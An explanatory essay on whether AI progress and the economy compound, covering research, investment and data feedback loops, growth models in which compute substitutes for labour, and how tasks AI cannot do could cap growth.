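# Is AI making itself and the economy more productive in a compounding way, and what limits the loop?

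## What would it mean for AI output to compound?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write software, answer questions and do a growing range of office and research work. The companies that make these systems use some of that output to build the next ones. They run AI-written code in their laboratories and buy more chips with subscription revenue. Output compounds when it becomes an input to further output, as interest does when a saver leaves it in the account. Some economists and AI researchers expect this process to speed up AI progress, and possibly the whole economy, until growth depends less on the number of workers than on the supply of *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI models.

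That expectation contains two claims that people often merge. The first is that AI progress feeds on itself, and the second is that the productivity of the wider economy does too. The first could be true without the second, because a model might become excellent at speeding up AI training but remain only moderately useful in a hospital or on a building site. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its model of AI progress, where "narrow" capabilities improve the algorithms behind AI, "broad" capabilities raise economic output, and AI research needs only the narrow kind to accelerate.

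### How a model learns from human work

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, a program gives the model the start of a passage that a person wrote, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word the person actually wrote more likely. It repeats this step over trillions of words of books, web pages and computer code. A function that predicts such text well has to reflect grammar, facts and a good deal of how arguments and programs fit together.

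Later stages of training use records of people's decisions. Companies pay people to write good answers or pick the better of two, then adjust the model towards those choices. A repaired software bug leaves an especially useful record: the complaint, the engineer's change, and the tests the change had to pass. The model can also attempt the repair itself, and training then reinforces the attempts that pass the tests. Every copy of the model can then draw on a fix the engineer made once.

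Running a trained model, called inference, is separate from training it. Training costs the same whether the finished model serves one customer or a hundred million, while inference uses compute for every answer. The two also suit different machines. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company trains its best models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper equipment. Laboratories also use compute to test research ideas before committing to a full training run. A chip that is serving customers cannot test a new algorithm at the same time, so it matters which of these uses any additional compute goes to.

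### Measuring productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 200 loaves in ten hours of work produces 20 loaves per hour worked. If the owner installs a second oven and the same staff now make 30 loaves per hour worked, labour productivity has risen by half, even though the staff are no more skilled.

Total factor productivity (TFP) takes the oven into account. It is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain, so it rises when the bakery gets more bread from the same staff and the same ovens, say by rearranging the shifts. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the handbook behind the official US figures, the two measures fit together roughly as follows:

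growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + a term for changes in the skills of the workforce.

Suppose labour productivity grows by 2% a year, capital per hour grows by 3%, capital earns a third of all income, and skills stay the same. Extra capital then accounts for one percentage point of the growth and total factor productivity (TFP) for the other. A boom in data centres can therefore raise output per hour without raising TFP. TFP is the growth that capital and skills don't explain, so it includes gains from better management and larger scale as well as from new technology.

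An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% more oven space produces 0.3% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to oven space is 0.3.

Inputs are complements when a shortage of one limits output no matter how much there is of the other. A baker with a warehouse of flour and one small oven can't bake more bread by buying more flour. Inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, as with gas and electric ovens. AI companies have already run into limits from complements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as the company's Claude models produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over which inputs are complements and how much the scarce ones limit output.

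### A higher level or a faster rate

Suppose an AI tool lets every workplace produce 10% more, and spreads over five years through an economy that otherwise grows by 2% a year. Growth is about 4% a year while the tool spreads, then returns to 2%. After thirty years, the economy is twice its original size, compared with 1.8 times without the tool. If growth had stayed at 4%, the economy would be 3.2 times its original size. The tool raises the *level* of output once, whereas a permanent move to 4% raises the growth *rate*. During the first five years, nobody could tell from the growth figures alone which of the two was happening.

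Levels are also the easier thing to think about. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and only then working out the growth rate. An economy that becomes X times as large in T years has grown at an average annual rate of X^(1/T) − 1, which gives:

| Size after 15 years | Annual growth | Size after 30 years at that rate |
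|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 2% (about the current rate) | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 4.7% | 4 times |
| 10 times | 16.6% | 100 times |

Growth of less than 5% a year would double the economy in 15 years, which would be an enormous change. Growth in the high teens would make society ten times richer within the same period, a much stranger prediction than it seems when stated as an annual percentage.

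A single improvement, however large, raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. For the growth rate to stay higher, improvements have to keep coming, and the hope for AI is that each one will help produce the next.

### Three loops

The most direct route is the *research loop*, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a working example, a coding agent of the same name that runs on Google's Gemini models and writes and revises code with little supervision. The models propose programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Through this process, the agent found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini's own training. The routine ran 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

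This is a real but small loop, in which Gemini helped reduce the time needed to train Gemini. Speeding up the routine by 23% cut total training time by only 1%, which implies that the routine took up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve had not sped up the rest. A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent had also become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, and one of its circuit designs had been built into the silicon.

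In the *investment loop*, better AI raises revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar describes this as a cycle in which revenue funds the next wave of compute. The figures are consistent with that, but also with OpenAI raising money from investors, buying chips, and then finding customers, so they don't show how much of the compute was funded by revenue. The loop can also run through a whole economy, with higher national output financing more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that version to be slower.

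In the *data loop*, using AI produces data that can improve it. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant for a change, runs the tests, corrects one line and keeps the rest. The exchange records what failed and what fixed it, and it can become training data that nobody had to commission. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, says that better products bring more usage and learning, which in turn improve the system, but she doesn't estimate the size of the effect. AI systems can also generate training data without customers. Of the three loops, this is the hardest to measure from outside a laboratory, because a million more conversations may teach a model very little new.

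### Feedback is common, so its strength matters

Most technologies arguably show some feedback, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more steam engines. Engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. AI has also shown feedback for a long time, so we learn little from finding a loop until someone measures how strong it is.

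Suppose a 10% improvement in one generation of AI leads to a further 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero and together come to a little over 20%, which is more than the original 10% but still a one-time gain. If each 10% improvement instead led to a further 12%, every gain would be larger than the one before. The formal condition for acceleration uses elasticities instead of these invented numbers. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts AI below the threshold for now, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

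Four ideas tend to run together at this point.

- *Feedback* means only that today's output is among tomorrow's inputs.
- *Full automation of research* means that AI can make technical advances at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost and without their help. A laboratory might reach that point and still employ researchers, because of regulation or slow adoption.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or compute.
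- An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues give it, means that capability goes to infinity in a finite time.

Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. A laboratory run entirely by AI would still slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than its AI researchers improved. Acceleration also does not require full automation, since people and AI working together could in principle generate enough feedback.

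Doubling times show the difference between acceleration and explosion. If capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 4, then in 3, and so on, progress gets faster without limit, but capability is still finite on every date. If the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years, and capability would become infinite. No real system can do that, so a model with this property describes a period of very fast growth that must end when something the model leaves out runs short.

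Writers use "recursive self-improvement", the most popular phrase in this area, for several of these ideas, so a headline announcing that it has begun is ambiguous. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do, found that some writers use it for any feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic uses it only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

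### From Good's machine to growth theory

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors.

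"Unquestionably" was too strong, because a machine that designs a better machine might find each further improvement harder. The claim rests on the premise that this won't happen, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a chronology that shows how long it took for that premise to be made explicit. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and called the event "the Singularity". In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the world economy, which doubles every 15 years or so, might come to double in somewhere between a week and a month. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.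 Three years later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky framed the question as one of returns on reinvestment, which is close to how an economist would put it.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) used mathematical growth models to study this question in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny, and they model research as many tasks that complement one another. Their answer depends on what share of those tasks machines take over, and how steadily.

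If machines take over a fixed share of the tasks once, ideas arrive faster for a while, but human researchers on the remaining tasks soon limit the pace again. Output ends up at a higher level, but long-run growth returns to its old rate unless discoveries arrive in proportion to everything already known. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and the growth rate itself rises. If every task is automated, growth can explode. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at any moment, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

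They doubted that full automation would be enough. If the best ideas have already been found, AI researchers face the same depleted stock as human ones. Physical laws may also keep some essential tasks from improving much; thermodynamics, for example, limits the efficiency of power plants. As a caution, they noted that the speed of machine calculation rose by a factor of about a hundred billion between the code-breaking machines of the Second World War and the supercomputers of 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

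## Why might growth come to depend on computing power instead of workers?

Faster calculating machines may have failed to speed up economic growth because people still had to decide what to calculate and act on the answers. If AI takes over those tasks too, more work could get done by adding computing power without adding workers.

A company can hire workers away from its rivals, but the economy as a whole can't quickly get more workers by spending more, because raising and educating each one takes about twenty years. It can get more chips within a few years by spending more of its output on them, as long as chip factories and the electricity supply can keep up.

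A trained model is also easy to copy. Its owner can load the same file of numbers onto another set of chips, and the copy can do everything the original can. A hospital with one excellent surgeon, by contrast, has to train the next one from the beginning. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that a developer can choose to copy only the best system available, while employers have to draw on people of widely varying ability.

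If a model can do a worker's job, then the chips that run it amount to a worker, and the size of the workforce depends on how many chips the economy has built. Labour then becomes *accumulable*, meaning that investment can increase its supply. The economy can spend some of its output on chips, which supply more labour, which produces more output. This is the investment loop on the scale of a whole economy. Each copy of the model needs its own chips and electricity while it runs, so compute limits how many copies can work at once.

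### Machines take over more of the work

Economists usually describe production with a formula like this:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, chips), L is labour and A is total factor productivity (TFP). The exponent a is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. In a competitive economy, a is also capital's share of income, about a third in many textbook examples. Aghion and colleagues use a version by economist Joseph Zeira in which a also reflects the share of tasks that machines can do, so automation raises a.

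When a is one-third, doubling the capital of a fixed workforce raises output by only 26%. Doubling it again adds another 26%, but the owners now have four times as much capital to maintain. Investment alone therefore can't keep output per person growing, and TFP has to rise.

If TFP rises by 1%, output rises by 1%, and if people save a constant share of output, capital eventually rises by 1% too. The extra capital raises output by another *a*%, which in turn raises capital by *a*%, and so on. In total, output rises by 1 + *a* + *a*² + …, or 1/(1−*a*) percent, so long-run growth in output per person is TFP growth divided by (1−*a*).

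| Capital's exponent, a | Long-run growth per person, with TFP growth of 1% | Years to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5% | 16 |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 23 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 46 |

Growth increases more steeply as a rises. Raising a from one-third to 0.6 adds one percentage point to growth, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 adds seven and a half. The last column gives the time the ratio of capital to output takes to move halfway to its new long-run level, assuming a constant population and 5% of capital wearing out each year. An economy that jumped to a = 0.9 would take decades to get most of the way to 10% growth.

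Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so this formula implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen. Yet both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues discuss two explanations. People may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, or the tasks still left to people may hold back the rest of the economy.

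### Machines that can do everything

If machines can do every task, a equals 1 and the formula shrinks to Y = A × K. Doubling capital now doubles output, because the new machines no longer have to share a fixed number of workers. Growth is then

saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

Full automation alone gives steady growth, but not necessarily fast growth. If a fully automated economy saves 25% of its output, gets 0.4 units of output a year from each unit of capital, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, it grows at a constant 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 5% a year. With a saving rate of 20%, a third of a unit of output per unit of capital, and the same wear, it grows at under 2% a year.

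Growth accelerates only if A keeps rising. If A rises by 1% a year, this economy's growth rate starts at 6%, reaches 16% after 70 years, when A has doubled, and reaches 36% after 140 years. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth keeps rising but stays finite. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" once world output rises by more than 30% a year, a rate this economy would take about 120 years to reach.

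Faster technical progress would shorten the wait, as would machines that did the research themselves. If machines did the research, more capital would produce more ideas, which would make all capital more productive. In Aghion and colleagues' model, output then becomes infinite in a finite time. Trammell and Korinek, who review the literature on AI and growth, conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

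How large the rise would be depends on how much output a dollar of capital yields once it can buy labour, and therefore on the price of an AI worker.

### What would an AI worker cost?

Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. At the hardware prices they used, enough compute to match it cost about $15,000. They put this worker into the textbook formula with an exponent of 0.7 on labour, let investment add to labour as well as capital, and hold technology constant. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

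cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit comes to $15,000, almost exactly their estimate of the cost.

This result is so close to the threshold that it depends heavily on its inputs. Some estimates put the brain at 10^16 operations per second, which would make the worker ten times as expensive. Growth in this model would then fall by a factor of five, to about 6%, before accounting for chips wearing out. If chips and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, the saving rate would have to double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. The $15,000 also doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu put an industrial welding robot at around $100,000, though they expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them.

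Other considerations favour faster growth. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. After ten years at that pace, hardware that cost $15,000 would cost less than $1,000. AI software might also eventually need less compute than the brain does for the same work. The biggest assumption is that AI can match the brain's efficiency at all.

Another objection is that people might not consume everything the extra workers could produce. A country that doubles its population may double its output without making anyone richer. But AI workers have no households to support, so their output would go to the existing population, and each person would have to consume far more without any new kinds of goods. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection has some merit, but they reply that raising everyone to the living standards of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times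 over with existing technology.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument adds back new technology. With twice as many workers and machines, an economy could duplicate every factory and double its output. If it also doubled its research effort, it would develop better technology, which every factory could use. A US estimate they use implies that doubling research inputs eventually raises TFP by about 25%. Doubling everything would then multiply output by about 2.5, and growth would speed up as the economy expanded. This would happen only if the economy could use its output to buy more of every input. It can't buy more people, which is why growth doesn't keep accelerating today.

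### Automation one task at a time

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how an economy might reach full automation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of figures takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal. As computing improves, machines take over harder tasks. Some tasks always remain for people if there is no limit to how difficult human tasks can be, but if there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and can do every task.

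Labour stops being scarce before that date. Suppose the economy's machines could do ten times as much work as its people. Once machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or 91%, there are more than enough people for the remaining 9%. Some people then have to compete with machines on other tasks, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. From then on, output is A × (K + L), so an extra worker and an extra machine are worth the same.

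In Korinek and Suh's simulations, growth is about 2% a year if automation continues at its traditional pace, and 18% if AI masters every task within 20 years. They set output per unit of capital at 0.5 and depreciation at 10%, and assume preferences that lead households to save 56% of output in the long run, so the same formula as before gives 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. If people saved 20%, the same fully automated economy would not grow. High returns on capital might well persuade people to save more, but 56% is far above even the East Asian rates that Erdil and Besiroglu mention.

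The result also changes if production needs something that investment can't increase, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh give this fixed input a weight of 10% in production and keep technology constant. As the fixed input gets scarcer relative to everything else, each new machine adds less than the last, and growth eventually stops. When they leave out the fixed input and let machines do research, growth becomes explosive and wages rise rapidly too. They expect both forces to operate in reality, but don't combine them in one model.

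In both models so far, compute is one kind of capital among others. Korinek and Suh add a version in which each task needs its own kind of capital. If AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, the economy has too little compute to use these abilities fully, and compute earns very high returns. Investors respond by building more until it earns no more than other capital. Growth would depend on compute in particular during that catch-up, and on capital in general afterwards. Korinek and Suh think the catch-up could be long.

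### Output in proportion to compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) gives compute a more permanent role. He assumes that some finite amount of compute can do any job, with robots where necessary, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work *bottleneck* if output can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or feeding people. The rest is *supplementary*, which might include the arts and hospitality.

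Restrepo proves that AI ends up doing all of the bottleneck work, even if people continue to do some of it alongside. If people alone did one bottleneck job, the supply of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until automating it paid. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute and H is the amount of compute that would replace its entire workforce. People and computers now add to each other, whereas in the textbook formula they multiplied. If Q and H are equal, doubling the compute raises output by 50%. If Q is 99 times H, doubling it raises output by 99%. As compute grows, output becomes proportional to it, and no other technical progress is necessary.

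When AI also does the science, output grows faster than compute because better technology makes every chip more productive. With Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the return to research, compute growth of 20% a year would give output growth of about 26%. Growth still doesn't explode, because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a steady rate regardless of output, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu let a larger economy buy more AI workers. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is therefore about whether the supply of compute can speed up along with output.

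### Wages

In Restrepo's model, a worker can't earn more than it would cost to do the job with compute. If $30,000 of compute a year could replace an accountant, no employer would pay one $40,000. People in unautomated supplementary jobs earn less than this limit, or employers would automate those jobs too. Wages stay above zero because chips doing a person's job can't do anything else at the same time. But wages stop rising with output, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero as compute expands. In the version with AI scientists, the formula implies that wages rise with technology, though more slowly than output.

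The path to that point depends on whether compute or AI capability is scarce. If AI can already do many jobs but there isn't enough compute to run it, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do the work, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the wages of the people whose jobs it automates.

Restrepo also shows that total wages end up no lower than in an economy without AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so the wider economy has to pay them at least that much. This appears to contradict Korinek and Suh's simulation, where the wage at full automation is about a third of its initial level under their starting assumptions.

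The two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation by compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage is the same with full automation as with none. But they start their simulations from partial automation, when the wage is higher because machines do part of the work and people are scarce for the rest. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, similarly point out that today's economy is already partly automated, so it is unclear whether workers would gain from full automation. Restrepo also acknowledges that the argument about an AI-free zone weakens if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

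### A simulation of the whole loop

*GATE* (2025), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, builds the compute-as-labour argument into a computer model of the world economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research into better chips and algorithms, and other investment. Compute used for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers", whose number on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. As digital workers multiply, output rises, which leaves more to invest in AI.

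The model holds TFP constant, so AI raises output only by adding labour. Technology still improves, because each dollar buys more digital workers as chips and algorithms get better, until the chips and algorithms approach physical limits. The economy gradually starts to behave like the Y = A × K case.

The forecasts are extreme. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlights the default scenario, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. That is half of what the world's workers earn in a year and fifty times the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project.

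Two assumptions help explain these numbers. The first is that the planner knows in advance how much compute full automation will take. No investor knows this, and the researchers note that uncertainty would reduce investment. The second is that software can perfectly substitute for people at every task, when many tasks would need robots. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that this makes some of the model's predictions unrealistic. But the model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would add to growth. GATE is more useful for testing how much each assumption matters than for predicting what will happen in a given year.

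### Which premises carry the conclusion?

The most important premise is that AI, with robots where necessary, can do all the work that growth depends on, which need not include every job. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional sport, where people pay to watch other people compete. Growth could continue without automated athletes, but not for long without automated power plants or mines if everything else were expanding at 20% a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that such slow-improving tasks would restrain explosive growth.

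AI also has to be cheap enough at this work. Thompson and colleagues point out that nobody will automate a task that a machine can do only at many times the cost of a person. They cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that human labour would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. In Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, raising the price of an AI worker tenfold turned explosive growth into something closer to a long boom.

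People then have to invest enough of what the AI workers produce, and other inputs must not run short. In Restrepo's model economy, doubling compute and labour is enough to double output. Thompson and colleagues doubt that such an economy would avoid shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals. They also question whether consumers would want twice as much of everything, since people shift their spending towards services such as health care and education as they get richer.

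Under these premises, growth is high but steady. For growth to accelerate, technology must also keep improving, or output must rise more than in proportion to inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, but they warn against confidence in that estimate because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

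More cautious assumptions give much smaller estimates. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ran simulations based on established growth theory to compare a world where AI remains a tool for people with one where it can completely replace them. On average, annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world, and the median difference was 2.6 points.

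## How much would the tasks AI cannot do hold growth back?

In the models that produce growth of 20% or 30% a year, machines do all the work that growth depends on. If people still have to do part of that work, the growth rate depends on how essential that part is to the rest of the economy. Economists call a necessary task a *weak link* if its slow improvement limits total output.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts the usual illustration, the space shuttle Challenger. When it launched in record cold in 1986, a rubber seal called an O-ring turned brittle and leaked, and the shuttle exploded, however well its other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer later built a theory of economic development on the same principle.

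Weak links also change what people spend their money on. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has had to keep up with pay in factories, where output per hour has risen sharply. Concerts have therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Spending shifts towards whatever stays expensive, an effect called *Baumol's cost disease* after the economist William Baumol. Aghion and colleagues applied this idea to AI and suggested that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

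Computers have already followed this pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income paid to computers peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use far more computing than they used to, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

### A ceiling on output

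The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. It is the percentage change in the relative amounts people use when relative prices change by 1%. Economists put it into a production function with constant elasticity:

Y = (Σ wᵢ × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the output of task i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Enough of one task can make up for the absence of another if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the tasks are complements and each is essential.

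The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 1/2, because both exponents become −1. Suppose AI can do a share s of the tasks, and people do the rest. Then

Y = 1 / (s/a + (1−s)/b)

where a is the output of each task AI can do and b is the output of each remaining task. Both start at 1, so Y starts at 1. If AI then does its tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, s/a shrinks to zero and Y becomes b/(1−s).

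If the workers whose tasks AI has taken over do no other work, b is still 1 and output grows by a factor of 1/(1−s). If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−s) times as many workers, so b also equals 1/(1−s) and output grows by a factor of 1/(1−s)².

| Share of tasks AI does at no cost | Output if workers stay put | Extra growth a year over 15 years | Output if all workers move | Extra growth a year over 15 years |
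|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 4 times | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% | 100 times | 35.9% |

This growth is on top of any growth the economy would have had without AI, and it stops after 15 years unless AI takes over more tasks. The actual gain would probably lie between the two cases, because some accountants could retrain as electricians, but not all of them, and retraining takes time. The cost of AI would probably also lower the gain somewhat.

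Once AI is cheap, making it free would add relatively little to output. If AI cut the cost of half the tasks to a hundredth and workers moved freely between tasks, output would rise to 3.3 times its original level. Making those tasks free would raise it only to 4 times. The share of spending that goes to those tasks would fall from 50% to 9% after the hundredfold cost cut. National accounts weight each industry's growth by its share of spending, so an industry with a 9% share could grow by 50% a year and add only 4.5 percentage points to economic growth.

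### How essential is each task?

The ceiling depends heavily on σ. For workers who stay put, Jones and Tonetti derive a general version of it, (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks AI takes over. It gives these increases in output:

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | A third of GDP | Half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

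At σ = 1, output has no ceiling, so unlimited software alone would make it infinite. That is a good reason to think σ is below 1, at least for something as specific as software.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily capital substitutes for labour, which mostly give values from 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that the value for tasks must be lower. When machines become cheaper, firms can also change which tasks they give to machines, so capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses 0.5 and cites published estimates that range from below one to above one. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where AI does a large part of the work.

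Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP. If AI did all of that work, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by less than a fifth at their value of σ. In a published essay, Charles Jones puts cognitive work at half of the economy and still gets a rise of only 19%, according to Conversable Economist. The formula gives the same figure for σ = 0.2.

Both results leave out what the office workers would do next. Suppose they moved into the remaining human jobs, doubled the workforce there, and did the work as well as the people already there. With cognitive work at a third of GDP and σ at 0.3, the gain would be about 48%. That is still small given infinite productivity in a third of the economy, but it is two and a half times the gain without the move.

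### What past automation suggests

To see how much weak links have mattered so far, Jones and Tonetti break down the growth of US businesses since 1950. They needed to know what share of tasks machines performed in each period. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it, a measurement they call "heroic". The tool estimated that the automated share was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

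On these figures, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth came from moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but their existing machines had kept improving, total factor productivity (TFP) would have grown 87% less since then.

Jones and Tonetti then project the process forward. In their model, new ideas improve machines, and the improved machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They run the model at two speeds.

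- If AI continues the historical pattern, machines gain 3.6 points a year on people. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, machines gain 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

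These estimates are still changing. An earlier version, from January 2026, included only the slow case and put the 2060 gain at 19%. Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the fast case.

Weak links therefore don't rule out double-digit growth, even in the model that gives them the most weight. Growth depends heavily on how quickly people's share of tasks shrinks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share fell from 67% to 19% in 73 years, halving about every 40 years. If σ is 1/2 and workers move to the remaining tasks, each halving raises the ceiling on output fourfold. For the ceiling to rise by 10% a year, the share would have to halve every 14 or 15 years, or every nine years if σ is 0.2.

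If the list of tasks AI cannot do stops shrinking, growth eventually slows. If 5% of tasks could never be automated and σ were 0.3, perfect automation of the other 95% would make output about 3.6 times as large without any workers changing tasks. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a percent a year.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The large gains arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Income per person in the US has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, the combustion engine and the internet arrived. Perhaps those inventions kept growth from slowing down, and AI will be the next to do so. Jones still expects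 AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Replies to the weak-links argument

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) is a response to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. One of Coey's objections is that in their model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies have the most to gain from automating the tasks that hold back the rest. In the example where AI cuts the cost of half the tasks to a hundredth, the other half accounts for 91% of all spending, so a machine that could do that work would have a very large market.

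Companies do have an incentive to automate expensive work, but they always have, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their attempts. The objection would change the forecast much only if AI made research on bottlenecks more successful than it used to be.

Coey also points out that the model can't represent AI improving itself. In the model, better AI helps research only by making the economy richer, which enlarges the research budget. If AI research has its own, faster feedback loop, AI could improve much sooner than the history of automation suggests. The wider economy would still gain only to the extent that the improved AI could do more of the remaining tasks. AI research may have weak links too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies the same kind of ceiling to a laboratory whose researchers move to the tasks AI can't do.

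Coey also suggests that the model include digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. Slow growth in human labour is the main drag on economic growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, and digital workers could directly reduce that drag. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building them.

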